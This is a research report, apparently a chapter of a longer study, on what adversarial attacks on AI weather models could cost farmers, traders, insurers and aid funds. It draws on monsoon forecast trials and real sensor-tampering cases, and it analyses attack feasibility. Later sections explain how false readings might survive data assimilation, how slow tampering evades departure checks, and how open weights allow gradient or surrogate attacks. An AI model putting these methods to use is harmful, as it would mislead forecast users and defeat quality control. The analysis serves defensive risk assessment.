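A farmer who plants too little land in June has to wait a year to correct the mistake, while a grid operator can replace missing wind power within hours. Nobody has measured what a manipulated forecast would cost farmers. The closest evidence comes from India, where researchers and the government have given farmers genuine forecasts of when the monsoon will start. A farmer who can't tell a false forecast from a genuine one will react to both in the same way, so false forecasts should change planting much as the genuine ones did. The evidence is a less reliable guide to changes in profit, which also depend on the weather that follows.

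### The trial in Telangana

The southern Indian state of Telangana gets about 80% of its rain during the monsoon, whose start can vary by weeks from year to year. An early start gives crops a longer season. *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) estimates from Indian harvests between 1997 and 2022 that a three-week delay lowers rice yields by 2 to 3.4% and cotton yields by 5.2 to 8.6%.

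In 2022, researchers ran a randomized trial with about 1,240 farming households in 250 villages, most of them with little irrigation. They offered a forecast in 100 villages, insurance against a late monsoon in 50, and nothing in the other 100. The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, which uses a statistical method rather than an AI weather model, and it reached farmers about a month before the rains. It predicted that the monsoon would start between 11 and 19 June, followed by a dry spell and then continuous rain after 29 June, which is almost exactly what happened.

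To measure beliefs, the researchers gave each farmer ten beans to spread across the two-week periods of the local calendar. Farmers put more beans on the periods they thought more likely. Afterwards, beliefs were 26% closer to the forecast date in the forecast villages than in the control villages. Farmers who received the forecast gave it some weight but kept much of their own opinion, even though a trusted local research organisation had delivered it and told them how often it had been right.

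The forecast was for the monsoon to arrive at about the average time. This was bad news for farmers who had expected it early and good news for those who had expected it late, so the researchers split the sample into thirds by when farmers had expected the monsoon. The table compares each third with control farmers who had similar expectations.

| Change caused by the forecast | Bad news | As expected | Good news |
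|---|---|---|---|
| Land planted | −22% | −3% | +21% |
| Spending on the farm | −9% | −4% | +31% |
| Share growing a cash crop, in percentage points | +2 | +5 | +17 |
| Harvest | −25% | −16% | +22% |
| Farm profit, in US dollars | −401 | −119 | −65 |
| Farm profit without flood losses, in US dollars | −341 | −96 | +498 |

The strongest evidence is that farmers planted less land after bad news, and spent more and grew more cash crops after good news. The profit estimates are very imprecise. For the estimated fall of $401, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about $860 to a rise of $60. Floods in early July also destroyed crops, so the last row leaves out farmers who reported such losses. That row fits the planting changes better, but it covers less than half the sample, and the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

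Farmers who received bad news also seemed to turn to other work. Their profits from non-farm businesses rose by about $80, while the good-news group's fell by $44, though neither change is statistically significant. Across all three groups, the forecast raised food consumption per person by 7%. *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that overall welfare rose most in the bad-news group, the one whose farm profits had fallen.

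A drop in farm profit after a forecast therefore does not prove harm. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) make the same point with decision theory in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*. A cautious farmer may be better off buying drought-tolerant seed even if it yields less on average. They recommend judging a forecast by whether farmers change their decisions. Changes in farmers' decisions are also the part of the Telangana evidence that applies best to a false forecast.

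### AI forecasts for 38 million farmers

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's start to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. A pilot the year before covered 9.45 million farmers in five states, according to *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*, a record kept by PxD, the nonprofit that worked on the messages. PxD also compared farmers in the state of Odisha who got both texts and voice calls with farmers who got only texts. That comparison can show the effect of adding a call, but not the effect of the forecast, because both groups received the forecast.

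Michael Kremer, a Nobel laureate in economics, estimates that such programmes probably earn farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spends, according to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*. Kremer co-directs the initiative that helped to produce the forecasts, so his estimate is not independent. It still suggests how much farmers could lose if a false forecast made them stop trusting the service.

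The forecasts relied on AI models of the kind that attackers have fooled on stored data. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) compared six AI weather models on the Indian monsoon, and the project chose ECMWF's AIFS and Google's NeuralGCM. Aitken and colleagues blended the two models' rainfall forecasts with 124 years of Indian rain-gauge data. Each week, the blend gave the probability that lasting rain would begin in each of the next four weeks, for areas two degrees across.

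That year the monsoon reached mainland India on 24 May, eight days early, then stalled for more than two weeks from 29 May. The AI-based forecasts predicted the pause, but many people had expected early rain everywhere because the monsoon had arrived early in the south.

In May 2026 the India Meteorological Department launched its own AI-based monsoon forecasting system. Every Wednesday it issues probabilistic forecasts for up to four weeks ahead, covering 3,196 blocks (subdivisions of a district) in 15 states and one union territory (Mukherjee 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). The agriculture ministry is to pass the forecasts on to farmers.

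The department's separate forecast for the southern state of Kerala missed by nine days that season. On 15 May it predicted that the monsoon would arrive there by 26 May, according to Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026), in *When the rains miss 'Ashar'*, but the rains came on 4 June. A false date could be more than a week out and still pass for an honest mistake. It is hard to tell from this case how much harm such an error does, because the whole season was poor. By mid-June, India's rainfall was 38% below normal and farmers were behind with sowing pulses and cotton, according to The Pioneer's *Bracing for a below-average monsoon* (2026).

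### How far an attacker could move the forecast

Blending makes the 2025 forecasts harder to falsify than either model alone. In simplified form, the probability $P_j$ that the rains start in week $j$ follows from

$$\log\frac{P_j}{P_{\text{later}}} = c + b_1 h + b_2 r_1 + b_3 r_2 + \dots$$

where $P_{\text{later}}$ is the probability of a start after the fourth week, $h$ expresses what the rain-gauge record suggests, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the heaviest five-day rainfalls in the AIFS and NeuralGCM forecasts, measured against the local threshold for a monsoon start. The remaining terms combine these ingredients and add forecasts of dry periods. An attacker who adds false rain to the AIFS forecast changes $r_1$ but not $h$.

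In the region around 18° north, if the rains have not arrived by 26 June, the historical record alone gives a 42% chance that they will start in the coming week. If false rain in the AIFS forecast raised the natural logarithm of the odds by 1, that probability would rise to 66%. In a week when the historical chance is only 9%, the same false rain would raise it to 21%. A farmer who plants once the probability reaches 50% would be fooled in the first case but not in the second, and one who waits for 80% would not be fooled in either.

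An attacker probably has less influence over longer-range forecasts too. AI rainfall forecasts become less accurate over the four weeks, so the blend can give less weight to them and more to historical data. The attack on GenCast altered forecasts about two days ahead, and nobody has tried to make AIFS or NeuralGCM predict a false monsoon date weeks ahead.

The difference in lead time limits how directly the Telangana results apply to published attacks. Farmers there changed how much land they planted and which crops they grew because they had a month's notice. Published attacks come closest to threatening forecasts for the coming week. By then, farmers have already made many of those choices and mainly have to decide when to sow.

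### What a false start date could cost

The estimates below are inferences from the trial, not measurements of an attack.

Suppose a false forecast predicts a late monsoon, and farmers react as the bad-news group did. That group planted 0.475 hectares less than similar control farmers. Control farmers earned an average of $971 from 2.12 hectares, or about $458 per hectare, so each affected farmer would lose

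$$0.475 \times 458 \approx 217\ \text{dollars}$$

Extra business income of $80 would reduce the loss to about $137. The true loss could be higher, because the bad-news group cut its spending by a smaller percentage than its land, and the measured fall in farm profit was $401.

The 2025 programme reached 28 forecast areas, averaging about 1.4 million farmers each. If one in ten farmers in a single area reacted this way, their total loss, before counting any business income, would be around $30 million. The one-in-ten share is a guess. A text message may persuade fewer people than a visit from a trusted organisation, although word of mouth could spread the forecast further. A farmer in Madhya Pradesh told the University of Chicago institute about sharing the forecast with others nearby, but the Telangana trial detected no effect on neighbours' beliefs.

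A false early date can lead to dead seedlings and force farmers to sow again and lose part of the season, according to Arun Shanker, a crop scientist in Hyderabad, quoted in SciDev.Net's *India’s AI monsoon predictions ‘inspire investment’* (2025). The good-news group in Telangana spent $442 more per farm than similar control farmers, which is a rough upper limit on the extra money at risk. Farmers would rarely lose all of it, because more than half went on labour over the whole season and they could stop hiring once the rains failed to come.

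Burlig and colleagues found that after the July floods, the good-news farmers reported about $200 more in crop losses than their control counterparts, because they had more valuable crops in the ground. The forecast was right about the monsoon's start, so these losses weren't caused by a false forecast, but they give a rough idea of what happens when farmers invest more in a season that then goes wrong.

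Weekly updates would protect farmers better against a false late date than against a false early one. A farmer who hears in mid-May that the rains will be late, and a week later that they will be on time, can still buy seed and prepare more land. To cause the $217 loss, an attacker would probably have to keep the forecast false for several weeks. But after a false early date, farmers may have already sown in dry soil when the correction comes. An attacker could get the same result by hiding a dry spell that follows the first real rain, like the pause in 2025.

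### The false rain over Iowa

Deng and colleagues don't estimate the cost of what Iowa farmers might do in response to a false forecast of rain, but most of those responses would probably cost less than acting on a wrong forecast of when the monsoon will arrive.

Changes to irrigation would matter little in Iowa, where rain alone waters nearly all the corn and soybeans. A farmer who postpones spraying because of a false forecast of rain typically loses a day or two. Removing real rain from the forecast would be worse, since a downpour soon after spraying can wash the chemicals off the crop.

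The harm from delayed planting depends on the weather after the false forecast. If it stays dry, a farmer who waits two days loses only those two days. If those were the last dry days before a week of real rain, the delay grows to nine days or more. But the attacker would need an accurate forecast to pick that moment. Some farmers would also hurry to plant before the forecast rain instead of waiting.

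The false rain would also have to appear in whatever forecasts the farmer checks. In Telangana, fewer than one farmer in ten got information about the coming season from the government or farm advisers, and most relied on other farmers. An Iowa farmer can compare the National Weather Service forecast with several commercial apps in a few minutes. As with wind forecasts, this helps only if the sources don't share the error. The harm would depend largely on how many farmers compare forecasts before planting, which the scenario doesn't specify.

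### What the trader would need

The trader can profit even if no farmer changes anything, because futures prices respond to what other traders expect. A corn futures contract in Chicago covers 5,000 bushels. If the false forecast moved the price by 5 cents a bushel, a position of 1,000 contracts would gain

$$0.05 \times 5{,}000 \times 1{,}000 = 250{,}000\ \text{dollars}$$

A move of 1 cent would yield $50,000 before trading costs. Both price moves are assumptions. None of the attack studies estimates how far grain futures move when a rain forecast changes, and without that number nobody can say whether the scheme would be profitable.

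The trader would also have to guess correctly whether the price would rise or fall. Heavy rain in spring can delay planting and raise the price of corn, but the same rain in a dry July would help the crop and lower the price. Targeting a small area also limits the effect on the price. Iowa grows roughly a sixth of US corn, so if traders thought the rain would destroy 2% of the state's crop, they would expect the national harvest to shrink by only about 0.3%.

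Other traders must also believe the forecast. Many of them can compare several models, and heavy rain that appears in only one may look like an error. The false rain could disappear from ECMWF's next forecast, six hours later, if that forecast begins from clean data. A trader exploiting the false forecast would have to buy before it came out and sell before the correction, while the market was open. Someone who knew the rain was false could also bet on the price falling back, and a quick correction would then add to the profit.

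A false forecast that lasted six hours would give most farmers little time to do anything costly. Keeping it up for days would hurt them more, but would also give other traders more chances to notice the error. In India, by contrast, a false forecast of a late monsoon could cost farmers in one area $30 million but would probably not move a national crop price. If one in ten of those farmers planted 22% less, the planted area there would shrink by only about 2%. An attacker who wanted to hurt farmers would therefore have more reason to try this than one who wanted to make money.

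## Insurance and weather bets: tampered instruments and payouts tied to weather

A grain trader can profit from a false forecast because prices depend on what people expect. Most weather insurance and weather bets instead pay according to what an instrument measured. If a policy pays out after a dry spring, its holder gains nothing from a false forecast of drought but can gain a lot if the rain gauge misses rain. This gives people who want to cheat a reason to tamper with the instrument, as two ranchers in Colorado did. French authorities are investigating whether someone did the same in Paris.

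### How rainfall-index insurance pays

Ordinary crop insurance covers a poor harvest or a low price, and the farmer has to prove the loss. Index insurance, also called parametric insurance, pays when a measurement crosses an agreed threshold, whatever happened on the farm. The US government subsidises a version for grazing land and forage crops, with payouts that depend only on recorded rainfall. It covered 291 million acres in 2023, up from 98 million in 2018, according to The Colorado Sun (2024).

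The farmer chooses a two-month period and a trigger, for example 80% of the normal rain for a square of land 17 miles across. The newspaper gives a typical premium of $200 for each $2,000 of possible payout, of which the farmer pays about half. The payout grows with the shortfall:

$$\text{payout} = \text{sum insured} \times \frac{\text{trigger} - \text{recorded rain}}{\text{trigger}}$$

A policy that insures $2,000 with a trigger of 80% of normal rain pays $500, a quarter of the insured sum, when recorded rain is 60% of normal.

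Each square draws on at least four weather stations, which makes cheating harder. Suppose that exactly the normal amount of rain falls, that four gauges count equally, and that someone stops some of them from recording anything for the whole two months:

| Gauges blocked | Recorded rain, % of normal | Payout on $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $0 |
| 1 | 75 | $125 |
| 2 | 50 | $750 |
| 3 | 25 | $1,375 |
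| 4 | 0 | $2,000 |

The payout from blocking one gauge barely covers the farmer's $100 share of the premium, but blocking a second adds $625. In practice, nearer gauges count for more, so the best gauges to block depend on where the insured land lies. The same false reading also triggers payouts on every policy in the square, so insuring more acreage increases the profit without requiring more tampering.

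### The rain-gauge fraud in Colorado and Kansas

Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers, ranchers from Springfield, Colorado, collected payments for a drought that they had partly faked by tampering with rain gauges. Between July 2016 and June 2017, they and their helpers covered, blocked or damaged gauges to make them record too little rain, according to *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado. Some of the gauges belonged to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. 9News reports that plea records mention at least eight gauges in Colorado and Kansas, while AgWeb's *Rain Robbers* reports at least 16 damaged stations.

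Both men pleaded guilty. The court ordered them to pay a combined $3.1 million in restitution and sentenced Esch to two months in prison and Jagers to six. They also paid $3.5 million to settle civil claims. The $6.6 million total is what the men had to pay, though it is sometimes given as the size of the fraud. AgWeb puts the false claims at about $3.13 million and the physical damage to the gauges at $11,000.

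Two agencies each noticed part of the scheme. National Weather Service staff saw storms cross the area on radar while the gauges below recorded no rain, and technicians kept finding damage they could not explain. Jennifer Stark, who ran the local office, told The Colorado Sun that nobody there had thought of deliberate tampering. The Department of Agriculture saw insurance payouts far above the historical average, especially in one county. Its investigators contacted the weather service early in 2017, and each agency's observations then helped explain the other's.

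The payments continued after the discovery. Bank deposits listed by AgWeb show that the two men received about $3 million in the last week or so of June 2017, months after the investigators' first contact. Prosecutors did not indict them until 2023. A former farmhand who had helped with the tampering and extorted money from Esch to keep quiet about it filed a whistleblower suit in 2020. He died before it ended, and his estate was to receive about $500,000.

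The false drought also triggered payouts to other people. Anyone with a policy in the same squares could have received money without knowing why, so investigators had to take care not to accuse innocent farmers. This would complicate the investigation of any attack on shared weather data, because people who took no part in it could also profit.

### A thermometer at a Paris airport

The Colorado scheme needed many gauges because the insurance combines readings from several, but a bet on a city's temperature can depend on a single thermometer. Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events, settled its bets on the daily high in Paris using readings from the weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport.

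On the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026, that station recorded sudden jumps of 4 °C and 5 °C, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). On the second evening, the recorded temperature had fallen from an afternoon high of 18.8 °C to 16.9 °C, then rose to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes as humidity fell sharply. Each jump set that day's high. Bets for the two days totaled about $1.4 million, and each day's volume was more than double the usual.

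NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one trader staked $119 on a high above 18 °C on 15 April and made a profit of $21,398. The trader paid about half a cent for each dollar of possible payout, a price that implied a probability of roughly 1 in 180. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that the bet was 20 times the trader's usual stake and that no other station in the area had recorded the jump.

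The evidence that someone interfered with the station is strong. The national weather service, Météo-France, told DL News it had filed a police complaint "based on physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and an analysis of the sensor's data. It is still unknown who did it. The trader deleted the account after meteorologists ruled out a natural cause, which looks suspicious but isn't proof of involvement. The methods proposed on internet forums are guesses.

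The French gambling regulator, ANJ, went a little beyond this evidence when it wrote in *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) that weather sensors "may have been hacked". Météo-France's complaint does allege tampering with an automated data processing system, and the Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May. But a physical trace on an instrument suggests that someone tampered with it in person rather than over a network. The investigation was still open at the end of August, according to Claims Journal's *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You* (2026).

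Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies parametric insurance policies for clients at the airport, was watching the same station and reported the readings to Météo-France. Members of a French weather forum and other bettors also noticed them. The losing side of any large bet has a reason to check the thermometer, but the losing side of the Colorado policies was the government, which took months to react.

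Polymarket has since switched its Paris bets to the thermometer at Le Bourget airport, so they still depend on one instrument. Its American rival Kalshi now has The Weather Company screen readings before bets are settled, partly by comparing them with those from nearby stations.

### Why a false reading is not a false forecast

Both cases show a motive for tampering, and the Colorado case also shows that people without special skills can reach official instruments and falsify their readings for months. Neither case involved an AI weather model. The ranchers had no reason to care about forecasts, and nothing in the reports from Paris suggests that anyone there cared about them either.

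The tampering is also very different from the input changes in the published attacks. In Paris, one value rose by 5 °C for a few minutes, while the attack on GenCast, run on stored data, spread tiny changes over the whole globe in a calculated pattern. Being able to warm one thermometer doesn't help a person produce that pattern. The pattern would also be useless for a contract that pays out based on one thermometer's reading, because a false forecast of 22 °C doesn't change a reading of 18 °C.

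### Can a false forecast move a weather bet?

A false forecast could change the price of a bet, though not its result. Kalshi divides the next day's possible high temperatures into intervals, most of them 2 °F wide, and sells a contract on each that pays $1 if the high falls inside it. Suppose an interval has a 40% chance of winning, and a false forecast lowers its price from 40 cents to 10. An attacker who buys 10,000 contracts pays $1,000 for an expected payout of $4,000.

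*Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) provides the best available evidence on how prices respond to forecast changes. It compares Kalshi's prices with the National Blend of Models, a US government product that combines many forecasts and updates hourly, across seven US cities and 7,590 market days. When the blend's forecast changed by 1 °F, the temperature implied by Kalshi's prices moved an average of only 0.037 °F in the same direction. At that rate, a false change of 10 °F would move the market by about 0.4 °F, a fifth of one interval.

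This probably underestimates what an attack could do. The changes Crosier studied were genuine and usually small, typically 0.43 °F. Traders may have anticipated them, because they can read many of the forecasts that go into the blend before the blend appears. A large false change would surprise them. Traders also take public forecasts into account. In Miami, the market opened within 2 °F of the blend on 98% of days, and across all the cities the market was only 3 to 4% more accurate than the best weighted combination of six public forecasts.

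An attacker would therefore probably gain little by falsifying one forecast, but might move the price much more by corrupting starting data that several models share. ECMWF's forecast alone would be a poor target because traders have good reason not to follow it on its own. Even after correction for its usual bias at each station, its typical error on the first morning of trading was 3.3 °F, compared with 2.4 °F for the market.

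The market's size limits the profit too. Kalshi told Claims Journal that trading in its weather and climate contracts was on course for $1.1 billion a year, or about $3 million a day across all cities and types of weather. A purchase large enough to cover the cost of a sophisticated attack would push the price back up while the attacker was still buying.

### Forecasts and the decision to buy cover

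A false forecast might also change who buys insurance, but the published attacks seem poorly suited to this because they change forecasts for the next few days. The climate and flood predictions that affect insurance costs extend years ahead, and US crop insurance deadlines make such a short-range forecast nearly worthless to a buyer.

| Cover | Last day to buy | When the covered risk begins |
|---|---|---|
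| Rain on grazing land | 1 December | January at the earliest |
| Corn in Iowa | 15 March | planting, usually from April |
| Federal flood insurance | any day | normally 30 days after purchase |

A 15-day forecast issued on 1 December ends in mid-December, before the first insured period for grazing land begins, so a false forecast could give the buyer no information about that period. Seasonal outlooks extend far enough, but nobody has published a targeted attack on one.

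The price guarantee in corn insurance is almost as well protected, because it uses the average price of December futures during February. If a false forecast raised the futures price by 5 cents a bushel on one of the month's about 20 trading days, the guarantee would rise by a quarter of a cent.

A forecast can still affect crop insurance after the deadline by changing when a farmer plants. The guaranteed amount for corn planted in Iowa after 31 May falls by 1% for each day of delay, for up to 20 days. A false forecast of rain that made a farmer wait from 31 May to 2 June would reduce that guarantee by 2%, on top of any effect on the crop. Few farmers plant corn that late in a normal spring, but many do in a wet one.

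Newer contracts have no such deadlines. According to Kalshi, farmers use its markets to buy protection that pays if a heat wave passes a set temperature. They can buy until shortly before the event, when a false forecast of heat could make them pay too much and one that left out a real heat wave could lead them to go without protection. A farmer who overpaid would lose only the extra money, but one without protection could lose a large part of a crop and get no payout.

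Home insurers in hurricane areas commonly stop selling new policies once an official watch or warning is in effect. Hiding a hurricane from the forecast could keep sales open for another day and let people buy cover that insurers would otherwise have refused. But human forecasters issue those warnings after comparing several models, so one falsified model may not delay them.

### Aid money that a forecast releases

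Some humanitarian funds pay out based on a forecast, so that people get money before a flood or storm, when they can still move animals, buy food or leave. In July 2020 the United Nations' emergency fund released about $5 million for Bangladesh before the floods there peaked, because river forecasts had crossed thresholds agreed in advance.

With such a scheme, a false forecast can directly cause or prevent a payment. Suppose the rule requires at least 26 of an ensemble's 51 forecasts to predict a severe flood. If 20 already do, an attacker has to add a flood to only six more. If 30 do, removing the flood from five of them blocks the payment. The attacker needs a much smaller change when the count is already near the threshold, and can check the public forecasts to see when it is.

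In the Bangladesh example, a false downpour at one city, like those in the GenCast tests, would hardly change the predicted flood, because the rivers drain more than half a million square kilometres. The river forecasts also used ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, which is harder to attack than an AI model. Such schemes also often require one forecast to start preparations and a later one to release the money, so a false flood would have to last through several days of updates.

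A thief would gain little from this, because the money goes in small amounts to thousands of households. A corrupt official might divert some of it, but that would require a second fraud. Blocking a payment is a more serious danger than triggering a false one. Funds expect to pay for some floods that never come, but a household that gets its money after the water has arrived can no longer use it to prepare.

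### Catastrophe bonds as a storm approaches

Catastrophe bonds are the most promising target for an attacker seeking profit. An insurer or government sells such a bond to investors, pays them high interest, and keeps some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The final payment depends on the actual event, such as the insurer's losses or a hurricane's central pressure as it crosses a mapped area, so a false forecast cannot change it. But a false forecast could move the bond's price before the storm arrives, because that price depends on what investors expect the storm to do. In September 2017, prices fell sharply as Hurricane Irma approached Florida and recovered much of the loss when the storm did less damage than investors had feared.

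Ignoring interest, a bond that loses everything if a hurricane hits one city is worth about 95 cents on the dollar when the chance of a hit is 5%, and 70 cents when it is 30%. If a false track raised investors' estimate from 5% to 30%, an attacker could buy bonds with a face value of $10 million for $7 million and sell them for $9.5 million after the next correct forecast. The $2.5 million profit is about 40 times the gain in the earlier example of a false wind forecast. The attack on Katrina, again on stored data, moved the predicted landfall in a forecast that started two and a half days before the storm reached land, which is about when investors would be watching a real storm most closely.

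Only a frightened investor would sell at such a price, and most owners of these bonds are specialised funds that follow official hurricane forecasts and several models. If only one model showed the storm turning toward the city, they might adjust their estimate to 8% instead of 30%, which would cut the profit to $300,000. Trading is also slow. Large investors trade through brokers, few bonds change hands while a storm is approaching, and a $10 million order could take longer to fill than the six hours before the next forecast. The broker would also know who had bought the bonds.

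## Whether such an attack could reach a working forecast service, and what would stop it

To profit from catastrophe bonds or hide a hurricane, an attacker would have to change a forecast that people use. No published attack has done this. All of them ran on stored data and changed the model's input directly. A real attacker would have to tamper with the instruments or the data they send, then get the changes through quality checks and data assimilation while newer forecasts kept arriving.

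### What ECMWF and the US services run now

The second version of the AIFS, ECMWF's AI forecast model, went live on 12 May 2026. It produces a single forecast and an ensemble four times a day, each reaching 15 days ahead. ECMWF starts the ensemble from the analysis it makes for its physics-based model, the IFS, interpolated to a coarser grid. An attacker who wants to alter the AIFS's input therefore has to get the change through an assimilation system built around a physics-based model. ECMWF describes the AIFS and the IFS as complementary and lets users decide which suits them.

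The AIFS depends closely on that analysis. When ECMWF upgraded the IFS, the new analyses raised the first AIFS's errors in 2-metre temperature by up to 20% (Clare, Hahner and colleagues, *Implementation of AIFS v2*). GraphCast and Microsoft's Aurora also got worse, while Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet hardly changed (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026, *Farewell to the external AI models*). The three models that got worse had all been fine-tuned, which means they had a last round of training on recent analyses. Fine-tuning improves their forecasts but makes them more sensitive to the exact analysis they start from. ECMWF fine-tuned the new AIFS on the new analyses before the switch. The episode shows that an AI model can lose accuracy even when its input improves, although it involved a lasting shift in the data rather than a calculated attack.

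In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) put three AI-based systems into operation in December 2025. The AIGFS makes a single forecast, and the AIGEFS produces an ensemble of 31 forecasts. The HGEFS adds those 31 to the physics-based ensemble for a total of 62, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). An upgrade of the AIGFS on 27 July 2026 improved its forecasts of rain and hurricane strength, according to the National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026).

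The US National Hurricane Center has used Google DeepMind's model in its official forecasts since 2025 (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). Human forecasters still make the final decision, but they have good reason to trust the model. By early September 2026, it was predicting storm tracks more accurately than the center's official forecasts, according to data in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026).

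### From a false reading to a false grid

Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker could change only the instrument readings, not the grid. They still consider their attack realistic because they limited it to the amount of noise that one satellite might add. But that limit applies to changes in the grid, and how far an attacker must change a reading to produce those changes depends on how many other instruments measure the same thing.

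The earlier thermometer example shows how much this matters. The short forecast has a typical error of 1 °C and each thermometer one of 2 °C. If $K$ thermometers stand at the same spot, each has a weight in the blended value of

$$w = \frac{1/\sigma_o^2}{1/\sigma_b^2 + K/\sigma_o^2} = \frac{1}{4+K}$$

At full budget, the GenCast attack typically changed grid values by 7% of the short forecast's error, which is 0.07 °C here. An attacker who controls one thermometer has to change its reading by $0.07\,(4+K)$ °C to produce the same change.

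| Thermometers at the spot | Weight of each | Change needed in one reading | Growth in the variance of its departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.35 °C | 2% |
| 16 | 5% | 1.4 °C | 39% |
| 96 | 1% | 7 °C | 980% |

ECMWF checks its instruments using departures, which are the differences between their readings and a short-range forecast. An attacker could easily hide the change if they controlled the only instrument over a remote stretch of ocean, but not if their satellite was one of dozens measuring the same air.

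Real assimilation differs from this example because each reading also affects the grid around it. An attacker who shifted many neighbouring readings from a satellite in the same direction would need to change each one by less than the table suggests. Patterns that alternate from one point to the next, like FABLE's, would need larger changes, because assimilation would average out much of the alternation.

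GenCast also starts from two grids, 12 hours apart, and the attack changed each one freely. In practice, the second grid is partly a forecast made from the first, so a change to the first would carry over into the second even if the attacker didn't want it to. Using a polar satellite would also complicate the attack, because the satellite passes over different places at different times, while each of the attacker's patterns describes a single moment. None of the attack studies ran its changes through an assimilation system, so nobody knows how much of the pattern would survive.

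### Working ahead of the forecast

The right pattern depends on the day's weather, and the attacker needs the pattern before the instruments send their readings, so the attacker has to use an earlier forecast in place of the grid. Such forecasts are easy to get, since ECMWF publishes its AI forecasts for free as soon as they are ready.

Finding the pattern is also quick. The version of the GenCast attack that looks 12 hours ahead takes 14 seconds, and one that looks two days ahead would probably still fit into the six hours between ECMWF's forecasts. The attacker would find it much harder to calculate which false readings would leave that pattern on the grid after blending, because this would require a good imitation of ECMWF's assimilation system and an estimate of what everyone else's instruments were about to report.

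The attacker also has to repeat the attack for each new forecast. ECMWF would issue ten forecasts in the two and a half days before a hurricane's landfall. If an attack had a 90% chance of hiding the storm in each one, and the chances were independent, it would hide the storm in all ten only 35% of the time. Delaying the warning by a day would require hiding the storm in four forecasts in a row, which would work 66% of the time.

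The chances are probably not independent, and Imgrund and colleagues point out that repetition could even help the attacker. Each grid builds on the one before, so small changes might accumulate. Suppose the only thermometer at a spot reads 1 °C too high every time, and the short forecast carries the resulting error forward unchanged. The grid is 0.2 °C too warm after one round of blending, 0.67 °C after five and 0.89 °C after ten. By then the short forecast has absorbed most of the error, so the reading differs from it by only about 0.1 °C more than it should, and the check meant to catch the tampering has little left to detect.

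Other instruments prevent this. With 15 accurate thermometers beside the tampered one, the error starts at 0.05 °C and never rises much above 0.06 °C. Slow tampering is therefore a danger mainly where measurements are sparse.

### A thousand trials, or one download

An attacker without the model's weights would have to learn by trial and error. Imgrund and colleagues take 1,000 trials as a low estimate, which would take 500 days at one forecast every 12 hours, or 250 days at the AIFS's four forecasts a day. ECMWF replaced the first version of the AIFS 441 days after its launch, so the model might be replaced before a slow attacker finished.

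The trial count also understates how hard the method would be to use. Each trial starts from different weather, which makes it hard to tell whether the tampering or the weather changed the forecast. Imgrund and colleagues think the attacker would need one perturbation that works on many different days, which is harder to find. Every trial would also involve tampering with a live service, so the attacker would have to escape notice 1,000 times before the attack itself began.

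None of this protects the AIFS, because anyone can download its weights. An attacker can run the 1,000 trials on a private copy, or skip them and compute the gradient. The same may be roughly true of the American ensemble. According to NOAA, it grew out of a research project that made its 31 sets of weights by fine-tuning GraphCast's public weights, so GraphCast would be an obvious stand-in. Nobody has tested how well an attack developed on one model works on fine-tuned versions of it. When researchers moved an attack between two less closely related models, from GenCast to GraphCast, it kept about half of its effect.

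Even if a service kept its weights private, an attacker could train an imitation. For a model like the AIFS, this might be quicker than Imgrund and colleagues expect. ECMWF releases years of analyses, a version of ERA5 prepared for training, and the software it uses to build its models, so the attacker could start with most of what they need.

### Forecasts made straight from measurements

Assimilation is the largest obstacle to turning a false reading into a false forecast, and ECMWF is testing a model that works without it. AI-DOP ("direct observation prediction") learns to forecast from measurements alone. It takes in the latest 30 hours of measurements in five six-hour blocks, then forecasts forward in steps. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (November 2026) describes a prototype that runs every day on live data but is not part of the operational service.

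The main change for an attacker is that gradients could be computed directly with respect to the instrument readings. Imgrund and colleagues expect end-to-end models of this kind to let an attacker compute the best false readings in one calculation, without imitating an assimilation system. The calculation would also no longer include the short physics-based forecast, which pulls each false value back toward what the atmosphere should look like. The prototype uses only some of the available instruments, so each one may have more influence on the forecast.

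More frequent forecasts would help both defenders and attackers. The software prepares new measurements every ten minutes, and ECMWF sees no fundamental obstacle to producing a new forecast every half hour. A false forecast might then last 30 minutes before a clean one replaced it. But attackers could also run 1,000 trials in 21 days instead of 500 days.

Such a model would also give defenders a tool. Mahendran and colleagues note that methods for explaining a forecast could trace it back to particular observations instead of to points on a grid. If a cyclone suddenly disappeared from tomorrow's forecast, a forecaster could check which readings caused the change and might find that they all came from one satellite. ECMWF lists real-time quality control among the problems still to be solved.

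### Checking the readings

*Behind every forecast* (Dahoui, English and colleagues, 2026) explains how ECMWF uses departures to find faulty readings and to track each instrument's behaviour over its working life. An automatic system flags unusual statistics and grades them by severity, and scientists investigate the cause. ECMWF shows the current warnings on a public page. Forecasting centres also compare their statistics with one another, which helps them tell a faulty instrument from a fault in one centre's processing.

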